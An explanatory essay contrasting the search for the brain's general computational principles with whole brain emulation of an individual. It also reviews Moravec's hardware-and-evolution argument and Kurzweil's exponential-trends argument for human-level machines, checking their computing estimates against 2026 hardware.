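# Reverse Engineering the Brain's General Principles Versus Copying an Individual Brain

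## What discovering principles and copying a brain each require

Researchers who want a machine to behave like a brain can learn from real brains in two ways. They can reverse engineer the brain, which means understanding how it works well enough to build something else that works the same way. They look for principles, which are rules of computation, learning or organisation that hold across individuals and still produce the behaviour in another material. Alternatively, they can attempt a whole brain emulation, a computer model built from measurements of a brain's parts and meant to behave as that brain would. An emulation that reproduces one particular brain, including what it has learned, is an individual copy.

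An artificial neural network shows the difference on a small scale. It is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights, which change as the network learns from examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network contains millions of weights. An engineer who has only the code knows how the units connect, what rule changes the weights and what error the training reduces. She can train a working network on pictures, change the design or adapt it to another task, but she needs the file of weights to reproduce a particular network that somebody else trained. An engineer who has that file and the network's wiring can run the same network, including its mistakes, without knowing how anyone trained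 it or why it calls one picture a cat and another a dog.

Full access to a language model's internals has not been enough to settle how it works. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate everything inside such a model, yet describes the study of those internals as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework.

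Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains divide in the same way. Anatomy and the rules of learning may have short descriptions, while what a person has learned is mostly a record of a complicated world. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a red one features in a famous song, and no short formula generates these facts. The conjecture rests on an analogy with trained networks, and Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that real brains may be easier to understand because of features such as strong modularity.

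### Neurons, and three levels of explanation

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when their combined effect passes a threshold, sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many synapses as neurons. Synapses differ in strength, and experience strengthens some, weakens others and changes which neurons connect. This process, called plasticity, is how brains store most of what they learn. A connectome is a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Besides this wiring, a simulation needs parameters, which are numbers such as synaptic strengths, delays and firing thresholds.

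The vision scientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding a device that processes information requires explaining its goal, its algorithm and its physical mechanism. In his example, a cash register's goal is addition, which is the right operation because the order of the goods should not change the bill and returning an item should cancel its price. Its algorithm might be the schoolroom method of adding the rightmost digits and carrying, and its mechanism is gears or transistors. Marr held that these three levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm using a different mechanism, and two inventors once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays noughts and crosses.

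Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, apply the same analysis to a brainstem circuit that helps move the eyes to the right position in cats, monkeys and goldfish. The circuit receives signals for eye velocity, *v*, and must produce a signal for eye position, *x*. Since position is the sum of past movements, the circuit must integrate velocity: *x*(*t*) = *x*(0) + ∫*v* d*t*. This integration is the goal, and it follows from the physics of a moving eye. The algorithm is how the network accumulates its input, and the mechanism is the cells that carry out the algorithm.

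Someone looking for principles works mainly at the levels of goal and algorithm, and hopes to describe them independently of the mechanism. Marr thought the goal mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Copying an individual brain means working at the level of mechanism. If a model reproduces a particular goldfish's cells and synapses accurately enough, it should also integrate, even if nobody has noticed that the circuit does this.

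The scheme does not fit every case. Marr classed synaptic processes as mechanism, which would include a rule for changing synapses, but Lillicrap and Kording consider such a rule the most promising kind of principle. Pillow (2024) once taught the three levels with enthusiasm but came to think they don't apply to many forms of inquiry. His reasons include the rise of deep learning and the failure of Marr's own programme for vision. Poggio (2012) preferred to update the scheme, in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*. The original version is good enough for separating the two projects, as long as "algorithm" includes the rules by which a brain learns.

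### What the search for principles requires

A claim that people can rebuild the brain's abilities from its principles depends on four things:

- The principles exist, and they are few enough for people to grasp.
- Data that researchers can actually collect are enough to reveal them.
- They hold from one individual to the next.
- A machine built on them produces the behaviour.

Whether the principles are few enough to write down depends on what they describe. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list of rules for playing Go well, and Lillicrap and Kording argue that any small set would leave out a lot of information. They expect an adult brain's skills to be at least as hard to summarise. If they are right, scientists might discover the brain's learning rules and still be unable to write down how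 an adult recognises a face. They would have to build a system that follows those rules and give it the experience to learn from.

The amount of data needed is harder to judge than it seems, because more measurement does not automatically help. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks whose wiring, dynamics, learning rule and full training history are known. It asks what would count as a statement of understanding for such a network, and how few measurements would have been enough to reach it.

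Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate generality with a case from cell biology. Gene networks often contain two components that inhibit each other. Computer models showed that this arrangement can act as a switch that turns on only at a high level of input and turns off only when the input has fallen well below that level. It does so over a broad range of parameter values, so an engineer could build the switch without knowing the values in any one cell. Copying is close to what Bechtel and Shagrir say investigators would have to do without such design principles: put every part of each mechanism into equations, find the correct parameters and simulate the whole.

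A working machine shows that its principles are sufficient for the behaviour, but showing that the brain uses the same principles requires evidence from brains. Marr and Poggio, for example, devised an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes to recover depth, then concluded, mainly from experiments on human perception, that the brain does not use it. They replaced the algorithm but kept the goal they had identified.

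### What an individual copy requires

The standard account of the copying project is Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report that grew out of an Oxford workshop. Its central hypothesis is that the copyist needs a database of all the necessary low-level facts about a brain, and the local rules that carry the brain from one moment to the next, and can do without an understanding of the whole. Critics dispute this, but even on its own terms the hypothesis leaves a good deal to supply:

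- Researchers know what level of detail fixes the individual.
- They can measure that detail throughout one brain.
- They know how each component changes over time.
- The computing power to run the model exists.
- Somebody can check the result against the original.

The level of detail comes first because how much everything else requires depends on it. Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation, meaning that at some scale the finer details stop mattering. An engineer, for example, can predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom. Turbulent fluids have no such scale, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have none either. In an informal poll at the workshop, which was informed guesswork, most participants favoured something between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside cells.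 Two thought that details as fine as the structure and location of protein complexes might be necessary at first. Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still describes the question of which biological details are necessary as central and unresolved.

Researchers have to measure both function and structure in the same brain. Mapping synapses requires fixing and slicing the tissue, so they have to record activity first. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that align function and structure from one individual as exceptionally rare.

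A perfect map of the brain's parts would not show what each part does. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the Oxford workshop and advocates emulation, made this point in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). He said the workshop's white paper dealt almost entirely with acquiring structural data and did not address system identification, the problem of working out how an unknown component behaves from its inputs and outputs. He thought that questions about the necessary level of detail depend on solving this problem. The rules describing how the parts behave also have to cover plasticity, the way synapses change with experience. A copy with frozen synapses might pass for the original for a few hours, but it could not form lasting memories.

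Sandberg and Bostrom ask that a copy's activity resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and that the copy keep most of the original's memories and skills. Requiring it to match the original spike for spike would be unreasonable because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow and even two perfect copies would drift apart. For an animal, they suggest training it before the scan and then testing whether the emulation retains the trained responses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field still lacks standard evaluation criteria.

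### Cases in between

Much of what people call brain simulation is not purely either project. Koene (2006) contrasts two kinds of prosthesis. A cochlear implant is largely a general-function device, like a wooden leg that comes in one standard length. A replacement for a musician's motor cortex would have to be specific to that person, because years of practice have shaped the tissue, and so would a replacement for the tissue that holds someone's memories of their grandchildren. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* similarly points out that an exact duplicate of a native Chinese speaker's brain would include all that speaker's memories and emotions, none of which anyone needs to understand Chinese.

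A generic simulation, however detailed, has the wiring and cell properties typical of a species and matches no individual's memories or habits. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a simulated organism assembled from known data about its species "would not be a true emulation", because it is not based on any individual. Its builders don't need to measure everything in one brain, but they must still find the right level of detail, the rules for how the brain changes over time, and enough computing power. Success would be strong evidence about how brains of that species work, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can recover what one animal has learned.

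Copying an individual brain may also draw on general principles. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its function in small animals, where researchers can measure nearly everything, then using that relationship to estimate parameters that nobody can record in a larger brain. A relationship that holds across individuals is a principle, even if a modest one about cells, so copying would depend on the search for principles for part of its data. Emulations could also help researchers discover principles. A summary of the report lists reverse engineering evolution's solutions to hard computational problems among their uses. Whether anyone could complete a copy without understanding the brain is a separate dispute.

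Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation in a way that excludes models that learn only to imitate. Let a brain's state *x* change by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) for input *I*, and let its output be *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model simulates the brain if, from a similar starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its own rule of change is also *f*, apart from a relabelling of states. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write in the author's style, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the author's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent an answer.

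Measured results for such imitations are mixed. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a large study of language models given detailed personal information about individuals. The models' answers correlated only weakly with those people's own answers (*r* = 0.20 on average) and were only modestly more accurate than answers from the same model without the information. In an earlier study, models based on two-hour interviews matched people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. The two figures need not conflict because they measure different things, and better models may raise both. Higher scores would still not make an imitation an emulation, because neither test measures how the model arrives at its answers.

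### Possible, achievable, inevitable

People make claims of three strengths about both projects, and often use evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. The weakest claim is that the project is possible in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom base this claim about copying on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything that a physical process computes. If brain activity is such a process, some program can reproduce it, though they add that this does not show the computation to be feasible. The thesis does not similarly imply that people can discover the brain's principles, since a brain could be computable and still have no description short enough for a person to grasp.

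A project is achievable with foreseeable means if known methods, or plausible extensions of them, can meet each of its requirements. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation seemed achievable by extrapolating from current technology, and they wanted any such proposal to name its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. In 2014, Koene complained that their white paper had not set out a concrete plan by which emulation is both possible and feasible.

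In 2006 Koene wrote that as neuroscience explains how the brain produces intelligence, "it will inevitably be possible" to build artificial intelligence at least equal to ours. This assumes that neuroscience will succeed, and the conclusion is about intelligence in general, so it does not directly support the claim that copying a particular person is inevitable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who argues from hardware, evolution and competition, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who argues from exponential trends and the genome, have offered much fuller cases for inevitability. Such a case has to show that people will actually meet every requirement of the project, and that they will still want to if another kind of machine does the same work sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves named artificial intelligence as a technology that might overtake emulation.

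## Moravec's case from hardware, evolution and competition

From the 1970s Hans Moravec argued that feeble computers were the main thing holding artificial intelligence back. By the end of the century he had a much larger claim. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms. He did not set the argument out as a list, but his writings from 1988 to 2000 rest on five premises:

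1. Everything a brain does follows from physical law, and computers can simulate physical law.
2. A computer running efficient programs needs about 100 million MIPS to match human behaviour.
3. Computers that powerful will be cheap before 2030.
4. Once researchers have the computing power, they can develop the software by repeating the small steps through which animal intelligence evolved.
5. Each step produces machines that people will buy, so competition pays for the next one.

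MIPS stands for million instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic operation, such as adding two ten-digit numbers. The first premise is close to the one about physics that Sandberg and Bostrom use to argue that emulation is possible. Moravec acknowledged in *Rise of the Robots* that people dispute it, but he saw no good evidence against it. Whether his case succeeds depends on the other four premises.

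### The retina estimate

The second premise comes from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and engineers had already written programs that did similar work for robots. Light-sensitive cells feed several kinds of neuron, which compare the light in neighbouring areas and at successive moments. About a million output cells, called ganglion cells, then send the results down the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treats each ganglion cell as detecting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

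- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS for the brain, which is about 100,000 times as large as the retina

The last line is the least certain, because it depends on whether the retina's figure is scaled up by volume or by number of neurons. The brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but only about 1,000 times as many neurons, because retinal neurons are small. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and got 10 million MIPS. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) gives the same total, a tenth of the 1998 figure. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that the increase came from switching to volume. His figure for the retina stayed the same.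 Scaling by neurons alone would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the 1998 figure.

Moravec preferred volume because he expected evolution to get the most computation out of each unit of it, given that two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size. This is plausible, but nobody had measured it.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. The check works only if one assumes that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as reasonable.

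Dividing Moravec's 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each. Moravec wrote that this is "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron", which can produce 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Such programs leave out the individual synapses, which hold most of a person's memories. The estimate therefore applies to building a machine with the brain's abilities and doesn't indicate how much computing an individual copy would need. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulation, listed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, start at 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for a network of spiking neurons, ten thousand times Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup>.

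### Whether the retina is a fair sample

Moravec measured the retina's output instead of counting its parts, so he did not have to know which parts matter. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Paul Hughes objected that the 1998 article's estimate ignored microtubules, which are protein structures inside neurons. Moravec answered that his approach already included every relevant mechanism, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

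The retina does provide such results. Gollisch and Meister (2010) reviewed evidence that its circuits solve a range of specific visual tasks, including distinguishing an object's movement from the image shift caused by the eye's own movement. A program that did all of this would probably need more than 100 instructions per output. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), notes that some estimates from deep neural network models of retinal neurons are higher. Those models show how much computing is enough to predict a cell's responses, but a program that needs less may exist.

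The retina may also be unlike the rest of the brain. Anders Sandberg, later co-author of the Oxford report on emulation, pointed out in the peer commentary that it is flat and highly stereotyped, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network. He made a rival estimate from the cortex:

- about 10<sup>8</sup> columns of roughly 100 neurons each, with each column linked to 1% of the others, gives 10<sup>14</sup> links
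- 100 spikes a second on each link gives 10<sup>16</sup> events a second
- one instruction per event gives 10<sup>10</sup> MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure

Moravec thought this measured the wrong thing, since tissue may do a lot of signalling to reach a simple result. He agreed that the retina is atypical and said his figure for the brain could be too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so evolution may have packed it with unusually efficient circuitry, which would make the figure too high. The figure would be too low if the rest of the brain evolved better designs because it was free of that constraint.

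Carlsmith gives estimates of this kind less weight because he is unsure what fully replicating the retina would take and how well the retina represents the brain. His own conclusion is still fairly close to Moravec's. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he consulted more than 30 experts and thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. That is ten times Moravec's number, and Kurzweil's is also higher than Moravec's. A tenfold error would not weaken the argument much, because it would delay the date by only about five years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.

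### Whether hardware brings the software

The fourth premise is much more vulnerable. Moravec's doctoral adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, believed the field was short of ideas. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He objected less to the third premise. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, McCarthy (1986) called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

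Moravec drew his evidence from the history of the field. Computers became vastly cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers used the savings to get smaller and more numerous machines, so the computing power available to a single program stayed near 1 MIPS. That power then doubled every year, to about 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots improved as it did. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle controlled by a computer of about 1 MIPS, took five hours to cover 30 metres and mapped a few dozen points on the obstacles ahead. Twenty years later, with 1,000 MIPS, Moravec's laboratory could process more than one stereoscopic view a second and map a room from about 100,000 measurements.

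In the peer commentary, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether these cases were representative. He observed that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because these areas seemed limited by processing speed. They had picked problems that seemed limited by knowledge, where he saw no particular reason to expect faster computers to bring progress. Moravec replied that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to skim intelligence off the conscious surface of thought. Most of it is unconscious, he said, and needs both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether that knowledge could be acquired as fast as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers. He claimed only that computing power set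 the pace of progress under current circumstances.

Moravec then offered a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer and the price of computing halves every year. Their machines reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If their funders dismiss all but ten and spend the savings on supercomputers, the remaining researchers have that much power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers. Without these, the date when the hardware arrives can't be used to predict when the intelligence will. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, called speed "just one necessary condition".

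Moravec proposed making up for the missing ideas by following evolution. Natural selection had produced human intelligence without a theory, through a long series of animals that could each survive. Engineers could repeat the sequence with robots, adding abilities in roughly the order animals acquired them. He wrote that "this path demands no great theories or insights". Engineers could also look at how animals had solved a problem, which he compared to peeking at the answers in the back of the book.

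Moravec thought computers were already repeating the evolution of nervous systems, and quickly. Worm-like animals with a few hundred neurons lived more than 570 million years ago, and the first electromechanical computers, around 1940, stored a few hundred bits. Early fish with perhaps 100,000 neurons appeared about 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits of magnetic memory by 1955. Extending the comparison to humans, he found that the capacity of large computers grew as much in a decade as that of the largest nervous systems had in a hundred million years, or ten million times as fast.

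I find this comparison the weakest part of his case, because it compares neurons with bits of memory and considers only size. Computers of 1985 had about as many bits as a small early mammal had neurons, yet they could do almost nothing that the mammal could. His basic point about evolution is better. It shows that at least one path of small improvements leads to human intelligence, though not that engineers can find such a path in a practical number of trials. Moravec put an upper limit of about 10<sup>18</sup> on evolution's survival experiments, which would take more than 30 years to run at a billion a second. Engineers learn from their failures and would need far fewer, but neither Moravec nor his critics could say how many.

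### Why he did not propose copying nervous systems

In 1993, Moravec called building machines by directly imitating nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious. He repeated this in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), and both times added that new instruments might change the situation. He also doubted that brains were the best model for a robot's controller, because a brain has to work with masses of slow components, while a computer has fast processors that allow other solutions.

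The approach he describes therefore differs somewhat from both projects. The robots would gain abilities in the order that animals did, and their designs would include the occasional biological detail. But their programs could work in any efficient way, so even a robot that matched a person might reveal little about how brains work.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected the re-evolution to pass through four generations of general-purpose robot. His estimates of the computing power they needed rose between 1993 and 2000:

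| Generation | Dates given in 1993 | MIPS given in 1993 | MIPS given in 2000 | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, reptile-like | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Moving around, finding and handling objects |
| Second, mouse-like | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Learning from success and failure |
| Third, monkey-like | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
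| Fourth, human-like | 2030–2040 | 3 million | 100 million | Abstract reasoning |

A first-generation robot would follow its program rigidly. The second would have modules that signal trouble when it hits something and success when it finishes a job quickly, and it would learn to favour the actions that had worked. The third would try a task many times in simulation before doing it physically. It could also model people, so if asked why there were candles on the table, it could answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners. The fourth would add a reasoning program whose symbols referred to things in the simulation.

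Moravec expected competition to drive the sequence. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner that learned its way around a home would open a mass market, and its profits would pay for cleaning robots with arms, then for larger machines with better hands and sensors. Sales, quality and capability would rise together. He argued that each advance would bring its makers and users wealth and a competitive advantage, and he wrote of "inevitability" for this reason.

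Moravec's own account of the robot industry shows how the process can stall. In 2000 only about ten thousand commercial mobile robots were working worldwide, and the companies that had made them were struggling or defunct. The most advanced robots worked, but buyers lost interest when they learned that every change of route needed an expert programmer. Customers wanted six months between mistakes, and they rejected robots that performed flawlessly for a month and then fell down stairs or rolled over someone's feet. The process depends on a long series of products, each good enough to pay for the next, so one unprofitable stretch can delay all the later ones.

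Competition also rewards products that sell, even if they aren't the next step towards a general mind. Moravec made this point about ordinary computers, whose users can handle the hard parts of a problem themselves. He thought the hard parts were unavoidable for robots, but manufacturers can often avoid them by building a specialised machine or rearranging the workplace.

Governments may also intervene. Moravec expected voters to tax and regulate fully automated companies, and he proposed that people who wanted to convert themselves into robots beyond set limits should have to leave Earth. If laws can restrain that technology, they might restrain or delay others. Competition gives companies a strong motive to continue, and when every step is profitable, it makes the outcome likely, though I don't think it makes it inevitable.

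### His dates against 2026

Moravec's prediction about the price of computing was about right. In 1998, when newspapers were warning that progress in chips might end within a decade, he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and can perform about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second. The comparison is inexact because these operations are not identical to Moravec's instructions, and the card reaches that speed only on work that divides into many parallel parts.

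It was less accurate about memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. The card has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less.

Moravec's robots are well behind schedule. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with abilities like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. In 2026 robot vacuum cleaners are common and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but household robots that can take on almost any simple chore are still not common purchases. Reasoning and fluent language, which he assigned to the fourth generation of robots, have arrived before the chores he assigned to the first. He had partly expected this, since in 1989 he thought the conventional AI industry would be selling "superb intellectual capabilities" by about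 2030, and he always held that seeing and moving are harder to automate than reasoning.

Moravec also said that if some animal or human skill still eluded robots once they had computers to match the whole brain, this would count against his claim that greater computing power leads to human-level abilities. It is too early to apply that test to human skills, given the gap in memory and the short time since such speed became affordable. The test is fairer for his first generation of robots, at the level of a lizard, because ordinary computers passed the required 5,000 MIPS in the 2000s, well over a decade ago. The delay since then means either that the retina estimate is too low for this kind of work, which weakens his second premise, or that software takes much longer to follow hardware than he thought, which weakens his fourth.

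### Replacing a brain piece by piece

*Mind Children* does contain a proposal for copying an individual, and it is separate from the argument about robots. Moravec thought people would not want to be left behind by their machines, so he described how someone might join them. In the version in *After Life*, the patient is awake, and a robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The operation then proceeds in layers:

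1. The hand scans the first few millimetres of tissue, building a three-dimensional chemical map and recording the pulses passing between neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and runs it on a nearby computer, which receives copies of the layer's inputs.
3. The surgeon compares the program's output with the tissue's and adjusts the program until they almost match.
4. The patient presses a button that makes electrodes override the tissue and substitute the program's signals. The patient should notice no difference.
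5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.

When the skull is empty, the surgeon connects the finished simulation to a new body. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec describes a variant that replaces clumps of about 100 neurons at a time. He calls such procedures "real, highly desirable, possibilities for the foreseeable future".

The third step is a form of system identification, which Koene found missing from the Oxford report. The rest of the procedure requires instruments that can record structure and activity together in living tissue, and control neurons precisely enough to stand in for the layer they replace. The surgeon needs what Moravec calls "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", so the procedure assumes that neuroscience has already achieved that understanding. It also assumes a robot able to perform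 the surgery and a computer as powerful as a brain.

That computer would probably have to be more powerful than Moravec's 100 million MIPS, since a program fitted to particular pieces of tissue cannot start with the computational savings of imitating a thousand neurons at once. In the variant, the surgeon occasionally merges several simulated clumps into a more efficient program, which requires knowing what in them can safely be simplified. The test is also too short, because a few presses of a button would reveal errors in fast signalling but not synapses that no longer change. By the time the patient noticed those, the original tissue would be gone.

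Moravec's reasons for calling intelligent machines inevitable do not apply to copying an individual brain. Evolution has never copied an adult brain, so engineers have no sequence of small steps to repeat. Competition might lead companies to fund partial replacements, such as the prostheses that Koene discusses, but Moravec did not argue that a market for those would lead to the replacement of a whole brain.

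## Kurzweil's case from exponential trends and the genome

Moravec expected engineers to develop the software for intelligent machines by trial and error, but Ray Kurzweil thought they could get much of it from the brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described two uses for detailed brain scans, which closely match the two projects. Researchers could scan the brain region by region, learn each region's methods and build them into machines, or they could scan one person's brain and recreate that person's mind in a computer.

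A scan meant to show how a brain region works would have to record the typical pattern of its connections, but the exact course of each fibre hardly matters. To copy a particular person, the scan would have to record the connections of every neuron and the chemical state of its synapses.

In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said engineers could take a complete database of one brain and recreate it in a large enough computer. They would have to understand the local processes, such as how a neuron responds to its inputs, "but not necessarily the full global process". Kurzweil said that if his own brain were copied this way in 2035, the result would act like him once engineers had refined the technology.

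To show that engineers could model the local processes, Kurzweil described an experiment at the Institute for Non-Linear Science. Researchers replaced some of the neurons in a small network of animal cells with electronic ones, and as far as they could tell, the network worked as before. Kurzweil said the result was not definitive. The experiment suggests that an electronic part can replace a neuron whose behaviour has already been measured, but the researchers did not have to recover a memory or a skill from the tissue.

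Kurzweil soon gave up the idea of copying without understanding. In a July 2006 lecture, published as Kurzweil (2007), he called it "very unrealistic" to copy each structure methodically with no idea how the whole system works. Nobody can recreate a person atom by atom, so anyone copying a brain has to know which features matter. People would therefore need to understand the basic principles of human intelligence before they could upload a brain, his term for copying an individual one. He now expected human-level AI in 2029 and uploading "not until the 2040's".

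### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's dates come from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He says in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. For example, engineers use existing computers to design the next generation of chips. If computing power *C* improves at a rate proportional to its current level, then d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, and *C* grows exponentially. He has also applied the law far beyond computers. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his prediction that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress, measured at the rate of its first years.

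The best-known objection came from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from their article in *Technology Review* and from Kurzweil's reply. Allen and Greaves wrote that such laws only describe past rates of progress, so they "will work until they don't". Kurzweil compared them to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas as a whole very well even though nobody can predict where one molecule will go. He added that a trend can outlive a particular technology. As engineers approached the limit of how small they could make vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement grew.

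The comparison with gases is too strong. Physicists can derive the gas laws from the statistics of molecules, so they know when the laws will hold, but nobody has a similar derivation for inventions. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits Kurzweil with knowing that every exponential is really a sigmoid or some other curve. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off, and its early data do not show where it will flatten. Aaronson disagrees with Kurzweil about the timing, because Kurzweil expects the trends to continue largely unabated until they reach fundamental physical limits.

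Computing has kept to the trend fairly well. By Kurzweil's figures, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or about one every 16 or 17 months.

Brain scanning from outside the skull has not improved as fast as Kurzweil's trend implied. Around 2005 he wrote that its volumetric resolution was doubling every year. Functional scans could then distinguish details of one to three millimetres, and twenty doublings would have made them about a hundred times finer in each direction, roughly the width of a neuron. The best functional scans of people still resolve only a few tenths of a millimetre, although microscopes resolve far finer detail in slices of dead tissue. One law therefore does not describe progress in every technology that produces information.

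Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of the computing power a brain needs is simpler than Moravec's:

- 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each = 10<sup>14</sup> connections
- 10<sup>14</sup> connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure, because Kurzweil counted what happens at every connection instead of asking how efficiently a program could do the same work. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used about 10<sup>16</sup> to reproduce the brain's functions, but 10<sup>19</sup> to simulate a brain in enough detail to upload a person.

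Kurzweil expected a personal computer to match the brain's speed by about 2020. The Nvidia card that roughly reaches Moravec's figure is about 190 times slower than Kurzweil's figure when doing ordinary arithmetic. At very low precision, Nvidia advertises about 3,350 trillion operations a second for the card, about a sixth of Kurzweil's figure. At the recent rate of doubling, closing the gap would take between four and ten years from the card's release in 2025.

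In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil accepted that very fast computers would not necessarily produce human intelligence. He said the software would come from a "grand project" to reverse engineer the brain, and he called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the human brain within 25 years.

### Evidence from models of single regions

Kurzweil argued that the brain has hundreds of regions, each with its own kinds of neuron, pattern of connections and principles of operation, so researchers can work through it one region at a time. He said people are wrong to think of it as one big neural network.

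His main example was Lloyd Watts, an engineer who had combined findings from dozens of neurobiologists into a mathematical model of the human auditory system. The model covers about fifteen regions and describes how each represents sound, transforms it and passes it on. Watts tested his software with psychoacoustic experiments, which measure what a listener can detect and tell apart, and its results were very similar to people's. The software could pick out a voice coming from one direction, which helped a speech recogniser cope with background noise. Audience, the company Watts founded, later sold noise-suppression chips for mobile phones. The search for principles clearly succeeded here, since the chips do part of what the auditory system does without copying anyone's ears or brain.

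Kurzweil (2006) also described a simulation of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps people learn skilled movements. The cerebellum contains more than half the brain's neurons. The simulation had far fewer, but it performed much as people do on tests of skill learning.

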